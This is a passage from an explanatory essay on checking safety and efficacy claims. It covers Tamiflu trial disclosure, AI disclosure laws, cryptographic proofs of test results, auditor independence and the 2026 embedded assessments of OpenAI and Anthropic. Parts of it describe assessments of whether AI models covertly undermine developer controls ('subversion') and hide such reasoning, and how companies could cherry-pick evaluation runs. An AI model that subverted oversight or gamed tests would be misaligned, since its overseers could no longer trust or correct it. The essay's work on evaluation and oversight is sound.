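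The reviewers then tried the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which held copies because companies submit study reports when they apply for approval. In 2011 they obtained tens of thousands of pages through a freedom-of-information request. These showed serious adverse events in trials whose published articles reported none. But the EMA had never received the full reports of at least 15 trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them.

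In 2013, after a public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche agreed to release the remaining reports. In April 2014, the reviewers published their new review along with 107 full reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, according to CEBM's *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*.

In its 2006 review, Cochrane had accepted that Tamiflu reduced complications. Its new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), found no good evidence that the drug prevented serious complications or hospital admissions. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and made nausea and vomiting more common.

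Roche disagreed with these conclusions. In *Response to Cochrane's Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data*, its American subsidiary, Genentech, objected that the reviewers had used only 20 of the 77 trials available to them, had ignored studies of patients in ordinary care, and had not used the patient-level data on offer.

The first objection is weak. Roche itself had told the reviewers in 2010 that many of the extra trials studied how healthy volunteers' bodies process the drug and were unlikely to be useful for such a review. Studies of ordinary care are also harder to interpret, because patients who receive a drug may differ in other ways from those who don't. The reviewers called the complaint about patient-level data "disingenuous", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Tamiflu spat* (2014), but such data do allow more precise analysis.

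A later Roche-funded analysis did use individual patients' data. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that the analysis found Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about a day in people with laboratory-confirmed flu, and did nothing for people who had similar symptoms but not flu. The analysis also found fewer complications and hospital admissions among confirmed cases who took Tamiflu. Tom Jefferson, one of the Cochrane reviewers, replied in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the analysis had no new data on complications or admissions.

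The two sides were partly answering different questions. Doctors often prescribe Tamiflu before they know whether a patient has flu, so the average effect on everyone treated matters to them. The effect on confirmed cases is a better guide to whether the drug works against flu. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a later analysis that used the released reports, again found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend the drug.

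Releasing the reports did not end the disagreement, but it meant that outsiders could check both sides' arguments against the same trials.

### Trial registers and published reports

The Cochrane reviewers would have known how many trials to ask for if Roche had been required to list each one at its start. US law now requires this for many trials of drugs and medical devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A reader can then see if a trial's results are missing or if its main outcome has changed.

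Many sponsors don't comply. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely to be past their legal deadline. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In its announcement, the FDA accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the 29.6% doesn't show how many of the missing results were unfavourable. Some of the trials had public funding, and some sponsors may simply have neglected the paperwork.

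The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*. But McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. A sponsor that expected this to continue would have had little reason to fear a fine.

A sponsor that registers a trial late may have seen some results before it describes its plan. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that up to 16% to 18% of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 2019 and 2022 were registered late. Only about half posted their results on time.

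The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also publishes much of what the Cochrane reviewers struggled to obtain. In October 2016 it began publishing the study reports behind applications for new medicines, including the protocols and statistical methods, according to its *Clinical data publication*. It does not publish individual patients' records or trials that the company never submitted. The agency later suspended the programme for everything except Covid-19 medicines, then resumed it for medicines with new active substances that its experts assessed from September 2023. It extended publication to more kinds of application in May 2025, according to Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*.

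Companies can ask to black out commercially confidential information, but they must justify each redaction to the agency. Of the first 46 sets of Covid-19 documents, companies proposed such redactions in seven, and the EMA accepted some in three. The accepted redactions affected 21 pages, or 0.01% of the total, according to a presentation by the EMA (2023). Covid-19 medicines attracted unusual attention, so their makers may have asked for less than usual. Still, companies seem able to publish detailed results without revealing many trade secrets.

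### What AI laws require

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety information. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with its AI Act. Laws that require outside audits are separate from these measures.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2026 |
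| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What they may leave out | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
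| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission |

The California report must include the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outsiders took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer can include this information in a system card. If it redacts a document, it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then compare the redacted and full versions.

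The law would probably not cover the chatbot company's 98% figure. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Most harmful requests to a chatbot involve much smaller dangers. Ordinary laws against deceptive advertising could still apply.

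Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption protects developers that make honest mistakes, but the lower penalty may be too small to prevent deliberate false claims. In the earlier example, the company stood to gain $10 million by announcing 98% instead of 85%, so a $1 million fine alone would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

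Under the same amendments, the public reports no longer include assessments of models that developers use only internally. Developers send summaries to a state agency, which keeps them confidential. In Europe, too, the full report on a model goes to the Commission, and the public may get only a summary. The EU's penalties could be much larger, up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual revenue. But that penalty is for misleading the Commission, not for misleading the public in an announcement.

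### Two partial releases by OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on mental distress among ChatGPT's users, though no law required it to. It estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version.

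OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems and would relax some restrictions. Two weeks later, Steven Adler, who had led work on product safety at OpenAI, wrote in the *New York Times* that people deserved more than the company's word, and asked it to prove its claim. He pointed out that the new figures included no comparison with earlier months, and he wanted OpenAI to report them regularly.

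Adler's objection was sound, because a figure for one period can't show that a problem has shrunk. The improvement from 77% to 91% was relevant, but it came from OpenAI's own test conversations and did not show how users were doing.

The estimates also depended on software that looked for very rare conversations, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change them a lot. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, or 0.05%. The true share with signs of psychosis or mania could be only 0.02%, and most of its flags would be false alarms. If it instead missed half the real cases and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 0.14%. OpenAI could have published the software's error rates and monthly figures without revealing users' conversations.

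In November 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower figure means better predictions.

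OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log loss per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced important results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

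This release was fuller than the one on mental distress because it showed how one measure had changed over several years. It also included some unflattering results. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would help competitors, and that they do not reflect improvements made after a model's initial training.

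Outsiders can't recalculate the figures without the code and the models. Mowshowitz reported a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. If newer models use longer tokens, each prediction covers more text, so the figures before and after the change are not directly comparable. The researcher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but accepted that it was possible, especially because the test used only a small amount of text.

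With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft then measured its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text and reported 0.819. The two companies' figures are comparable because both divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's result shows that another company can use the test without publishing it. It doesn't verify OpenAI's figures, because Microsoft did not report measuring OpenAI's models. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it is not a disinterested checker.

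When one company publishes data, it can also weaken another's reasons for secrecy. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who argued that perplexity figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them, and called on Anthropic to publish its own. Mowshowitz thought that securities law might prevent Anthropic from doing so until mid-December, because it had recently sold shares to the public.

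### Proving a claim without releasing the data

If the chatbot company can't publish its test set, it can still prove some facts about the test. The cheapest method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint using a good hash function. The company could use one as follows:

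1. Before the test, it writes a file containing the requests, the grading rule, the version of the chatbot and the planned number of runs.
2. It adds a long random number, called a salt, and calculates the hash of the file and salt together.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere that outsiders can confirm the date.
4. It runs the test and announces the result.
5. Later, it gives the file and salt to an inspector, who recalculates the hash. If the two hashes match, the company has not changed the file.

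The salt prevents outsiders from guessing the contents. If the company hashed only a score with one decimal place, an outsider could try all 1,001 possible scores in a moment.

The company can also hash each request separately, with its own salt, and let an inspector pick 50 at random to examine. If the company had replaced 10% of its 2,000 requests after publishing the hashes, the inspector would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one replacement. If it had replaced 1%, the chance would be about 40%.

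All this takes almost no effort, but a hash doesn't show that the file is accurate. A company could also publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the one that suited its results. Readers should therefore ask it to reveal every plan it hashed for that test.

An outside organization can instead write the test and keep the questions secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps about 12,000 of the prompts in its AILuminate safety test private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them. But if the model runs only on the developer's computers, the tester must send the prompts there, and the developer could save them. The outside organization must also publish every result, or developers can select among private scores as they could on Chatbot Arena.

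A secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner, can keep both the test questions and the model secret. The developer and the tester agree on a program that runs the test and reveals only the score. The enclave's chip hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. Both parties check that the hash matches the agreed program before they send in the encrypted model and questions. The enclave then runs the test and signs the score.

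OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, demonstrated the idea with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 rather than a secret one. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a similar prototype in 2025 and tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1. The extra computing time can be small. In 2024 engineers at Phala, a cloud-computing company, found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical chatbot queries by less than 7%. Preparing the software and persuading both parties' security staff to approve it would probably be a greater burden.

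Enclaves also require trust in the hardware. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could steal its secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. That person could then forge a signature for a test that never ran. The machine should therefore be somewhere neither the developer nor the tester controls.

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware to show that a calculation was correct, and it can do so without revealing the secret numbers involved. The company first publishes a commitment, similar to a salted hash, to the billions of numbers (parameters) that determine its model's replies. Software then converts the calculation of the score into polynomials that match only if every step is correct.

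The checker compares the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than one million points. If the checker chooses from 10³⁸ points, a false calculation has at most a one in 10³² chance of passing. Additional random numbers hide the parameters, so the checker learns the score but not how the model works.

These proofs take much more computing than the test itself. A 2024 paper reports that a system called zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 2,000 replies would take about three weeks on one graphics processor. The most advanced models are probably many times larger. A 2025 system, zkGPT, took under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model.

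The company would also have to prove that its grading software ran correctly, which would take more work. If people graded the replies, the company could prove that it added up their grades correctly, but not that the grades were right.

None of these methods proves that the company chose the right test. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could certify that the chatbot refused 98% of 2,000 blunt requests in English, even if it complied whenever somebody rephrased them. Either could also certify a score that was wrong because the grading software counted every apology as a refusal.

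Neither a hash nor a proof shows that the company didn't discard other runs. The company could try five test sets in private, find the one on which the chatbot did best, and only then publish a hash or pay for a proof. The hash or proof would still be genuine, because it covers only the run that the company chose to certify.

An outsider can prevent much of this selection by choosing the requests after the company has committed to one version of the chatbot. For example, the outsider could draw 2,000 requests at random from a secret pool of 20,000, allow one attempt, and publish the score whatever it is. The company then could not choose among test sets or runs. But someone independent would still have to read the requests in the pool and decide whether they resemble what attackers send.

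## Sending in an outside assessor

A cryptographic proof can show that the company ran the test it committed to, but somebody still has to judge whether the test was sensible. The company could let an outside assessor, a person or body it doesn't employ, examine the unpublished evidence. Readers then have to decide how far to trust the assessor, who may have reasons to please the company.

### The Gujarat experiment

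Some of the best evidence on what makes auditors truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. The other factories kept the old system. Under the new terms:

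1. Factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
3. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not.

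If auditors under the old system never accused a clean factory, then out of every 100 factories they passed all 41 clean ones and 52 of the 59 that broke the limit. A pass therefore raised the chance that a factory was clean only from 41% to 44% (41 of 93). If the new terms cut false passes by 80%, from 52 to about 10, a pass would raise that chance to about 80%.

The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so it didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new terms also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

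The researchers made several changes at once, so their results don't show how much each one helped. The experiment also had advantages that an assessment of an AI company may lack. Technicians could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, and a regulator could punish the factories. A buyer of the chatbot could still use repeat checks by asking a second assessor to regrade some of the replies that the first had approved.

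### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, worked under terms much like the old ones in Gujarat when it audited the American energy company Enron. Enron chose Andersen and in 2000 paid it $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services, such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts in which Enron used partnerships to hide debts and losses.

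In February 2001 senior Andersen staff discussed whether to drop Enron as a client and decided to keep it. According to a note of the meeting, fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen took him off Enron work. In November Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt.

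Enron's fees to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm. Andersen would have done far better to lose the client. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did, so the firm's interest in its reputation didn't protect Enron's investors. Fees may not explain every failure, since Enron also kept information from its auditors.

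The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, stopped accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also set up a board to inspect the auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

### What a clean sample shows

Even an honest assessor rarely has time to read everything. Suppose the chatbot company graded 1,960 of 2,000 replies as refusals. An assessor draws 60 of those 1,960 at random and finds that the company graded all 60 correctly.

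If 5% of the grades were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% are wrong, because a higher error rate would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in 20. But an error rate of 5% remains possible, and in that case 98 of the answers graded as refusals were harmful and the chatbot blocked 93% of the requests rather than 98%.

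If an assessor finds no mistakes in *n* random records, the upper limit on the mistake rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. To bring the limit down to 1%, the assessor would have to read about 300 replies without finding a mistake. The chatbot's true score would then be 97% or more. A single mistake among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

None of this works if the company chose the 60 replies, because it could have picked 60 good ones and left out 1,900 bad ones. A random draw from an incomplete list has a similar weakness. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. An assessor should check the list against records the company didn't prepare for the assessment, such as computing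 bills or system logs.

The assessor also has to recognise faults when she sees them. If she misses half of them, the upper limit on the fault rate after 60 apparently clean records rises from 5% to about 10%. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they judged the agents much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An assessor who uses agents can estimate what share of faults they miss by adding records with known faults and counting how many they find.

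Random samples are also likely to miss rare faults. If one reply in 1,000 gives usable help with a weapon, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including one. To find such replies, the assessor should search for suspicious ones, but if the search finds nothing, the assessor can't easily use that result to estimate what percentage of replies are faulty.

### What to ask about an assessment

| Question | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
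|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | A fund that the company doesn't control, whatever the assessor finds | The company, which also buys other services from the assessor |
| Who sets the scope? | The assessor, who can follow up on surprises | The company, which chose the model, the dates and the questions |
| What did the assessor see? | Raw records that the assessor selected | Summaries, or records that the company selected |
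| Whom could the assessor interview? | Any relevant employee, in private | Employees picked by the company, with a manager present |
| Who controls publication? | The assessor, apart from narrow limits agreed in advance | The company, which must approve the report |
| Does the report disclose redactions? | Yes, and it explains how they affect the conclusions | No, so readers can't tell whether anything is missing |

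Most assessments will have some good answers and some bad ones. An assessor that takes the company's money but chooses which records to examine and publishes freely may be more useful than an unpaid one that sees only a slide show.

Control over publication matters partly because a company can hire several assessors. In the earlier calculation, the reader gave the 98% claim a 53% chance of being true. Confirmation by an assessor who confirmed 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones raised that to 84%. Suppose the company secretly hires five such assessors, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes one favourable report. It would almost certainly get at least one if the claim were true, but it would have a 67% chance of getting one even if the claim were false. The published report then raises the reader's belief only to 63%, so it is as important to ask how many assessors the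 company hired as how many times it ran the test.

A redaction right, the company's contractual power to remove material from the assessor's published report, can have a similar effect. If the assessor is allowed to say that something was removed and whether it changes the conclusion, readers can take the omission into account. Otherwise they may mistake a shortened list of problems for a complete one.

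In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommended that assessments inside AI companies run continuously, with detailed reports at least every three months. They also wanted clear rules on whom assessors should alert if they find something serious. A warning about a danger is of little use if it has to wait months for the next report.

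### Assurance levels and agreed claims

Two honest assessors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At the lower levels, the auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular AI system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company, including its staff, its security and how it makes decisions. At the highest level, they should be able to rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

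AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the proposal appeared, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. The leading companies should soon move to AAL-2, which requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's own statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

An assessor checking the 98% figure at a low level might accept the company's word that its list of test runs was complete. At a higher level, the assessor would look for missing runs and ask whether the company used the chatbot internally without the same filters. A report should therefore state its level next to its conclusion, along with when the conclusion expires, since a model can change within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends withdrawing a finding automatically once its main assumptions no longer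 hold. Many of the people who wrote it work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, though this doesn't make the scale less useful.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, builds its assessments around specific claims. For its work at OpenAI, it will examine whether models covertly undermine the controls that developers place on them, which it calls subversion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

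1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, somebody could detect it.

Listing the claims makes it easier to see what evidence each one needs and how they depend on each other. Training data and records of how the company scored the model's answers are relevant to the first claim, while the third requires records of everyday use. If the fourth is false, records that show no subversion support the third much less, because models could have attempted it without leaving visible signs.

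OpenAI has also written that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test setup was meant to address. But an assessor who sees only the evidence for the agreed claims may miss a problem nobody thought to include. An assessor checking a claim about single messages in English, for example, would have no reason to open the Spanish logs. The assessor should be able to add claims after seeing the evidence.

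### The arrangements made in 2026

Until 2026, outside assessors mostly tested AI models from outside the company, shortly before release. That year companies began to allow embedded assessments, in which assessors work inside the company with access to its internal systems or staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea for the whole industry in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". The table compares the terms that followed. Some come from the companies and others from the assessors' publications, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

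| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI: one researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort and on OpenAI's devices | A broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact without the assessors being free to disclose it |
| METR at Anthropic: six people, announced in October | Systems roughly equivalent to those open to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
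| Apollo at OpenAI: six people for four months, announced in November | Code, data and models relevant to the agreed claims, and staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, and Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI: announced in November | Versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
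| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks on site, announced in November | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings for OpenAI and the public, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI: announced in November | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

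The summer pilot gave its two researchers a close look at OpenAI's systems, but the public learned little from it. Reuters reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a summary. They expected to be able to disclose more in future assessments.

METR has the broadest terms at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR's staff have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. METR can explain and dispute redactions, so readers of its later report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research could at least learn that some details were missing.

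Anthropic gives other outside assessors less access than METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third. SecureBio, which made the virology test that OpenAI used on o3, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reviewing a company's own argument is narrower than gathering evidence independently, because the company has already chosen which evidence to present.

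OpenAI's November agreements have more detailed rules for Apollo. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

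The attestation rule gives OpenAI some control over interview evidence, but readers who know that OpenAI refused to attest to a claim can still learn something from the refusal, as with any company that won't answer a specific question. They should be cautious, because OpenAI might refuse to confirm a rumour that it hadn't been able to check.

### Payment and other ties

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the fee as a source of pressure, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic, by contrast, will directly fund the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

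That relationship appears to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that a group of assessment organisations published in September. The letter asks companies not to use assessors with whom they have other significant business. It also calls for several assessors with different expertise, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, openness about methods and terms, and protection from retaliation. That protection would give assessors funding they could count on even after publishing something the company disliked, a security Andersen did not have at Enron.

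Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the internal workings of AI models, has a different tie to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work can still make models safer, but a reader who wants an independent judgement should give it less weight than an assessment written mainly for the public.

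Assessors without contracts may have personal and financial ties to the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members and finds many connections with AI companies and with charities that fund work on AI risk. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's independence standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that assessors' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

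These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong. People who understand how AI companies train models have often worked for one, and excluding them all would leave few competent assessors. But a pending job offer is easy to disclose, and an assessor who has one can step aside. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its assessments of that company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors.

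Assessors' wish to be invited back is harder to remove. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that worry about discouraging companies from inviting assessors after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They also said that they stood by their findings and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

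That admission doesn't obviously benefit METR and Redwood, so it deserves some extra trust. It also shows that refusing payment isn't enough to make an assessor independent. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their assessors, whereas under the new terms in Gujarat, the factories had no say in who audited them. An auditor there could report high emissions without risking the next assignment.

### Trade secrets and editorial control

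The companies have their own reason to be careful, because an assessor who spends months inside one AI company and then works at a rival could pass on valuable methods, even by accident. Reuters reported in October that the companies and assessors had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams work, and barring assessors from working at two companies at once.

Both precautions have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to speak frankly in front of a colleague whose job is to watch the conversation. A ban on working for two companies at once would further reduce the small number of qualified assessors, and might make each of them more dependent on a single company. A company could instead restrict its most valuable secrets to one or two assessors, who would read them on its premises and sign a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team could then work more freely.

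The dispute becomes difficult when the same information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A new training method might give a company an advantage over its rivals and also make its models more likely to deceive people. If the company redacts the method, readers may not understand the assessor's warning. The assessor could at least publish the conclusion, say that the evidence is confidential, and show the full report to the company's board or a regulator.

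Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what assessors could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some assessors had apparently progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new assessors. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

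Contracts can be stricter than public statements. Reuters saw one that could bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The company's control depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything an assessor learns on the premises, the company can in effect veto publication. Readers therefore have good reason to ask for the contract's publication terms, which a company can usually release without revealing anything about its models.

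### Objections to OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's November announcement drew criticism mainly because it offered less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected to the assessments' narrow scope and said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

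Under the interview rule, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees from reporting hidden problems, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but anyone can check his criticism by comparing the promise with the published terms.

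OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run and the access that OpenAI agreed to. Even a thorough assessment of that run won't show how OpenAI's other models behave. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticised the company for giving each assessor different terms.

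OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims.

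The lack of standards reasonably explains some differences between companies. It explains the gap between OpenAI's promise and its terms less well, since Anthropic had announced broader access for METR a month earlier and the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions in September. In OpenAI's favour, it brought in four organisations with different expertise, as the forum's letter recommends. Apollo's freedom to explain redactions is also a clear improvement on the summer pilot. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they didn't meet Altman's commitment, and he hoped OpenAI would build on them to meet it.

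In December, researchers from Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. If so, Apollo's wording will matter, because Apollo could report the same search as either "we found no subversion" or "we could not see enough to tell", and only the first sounds like good news for OpenAI.

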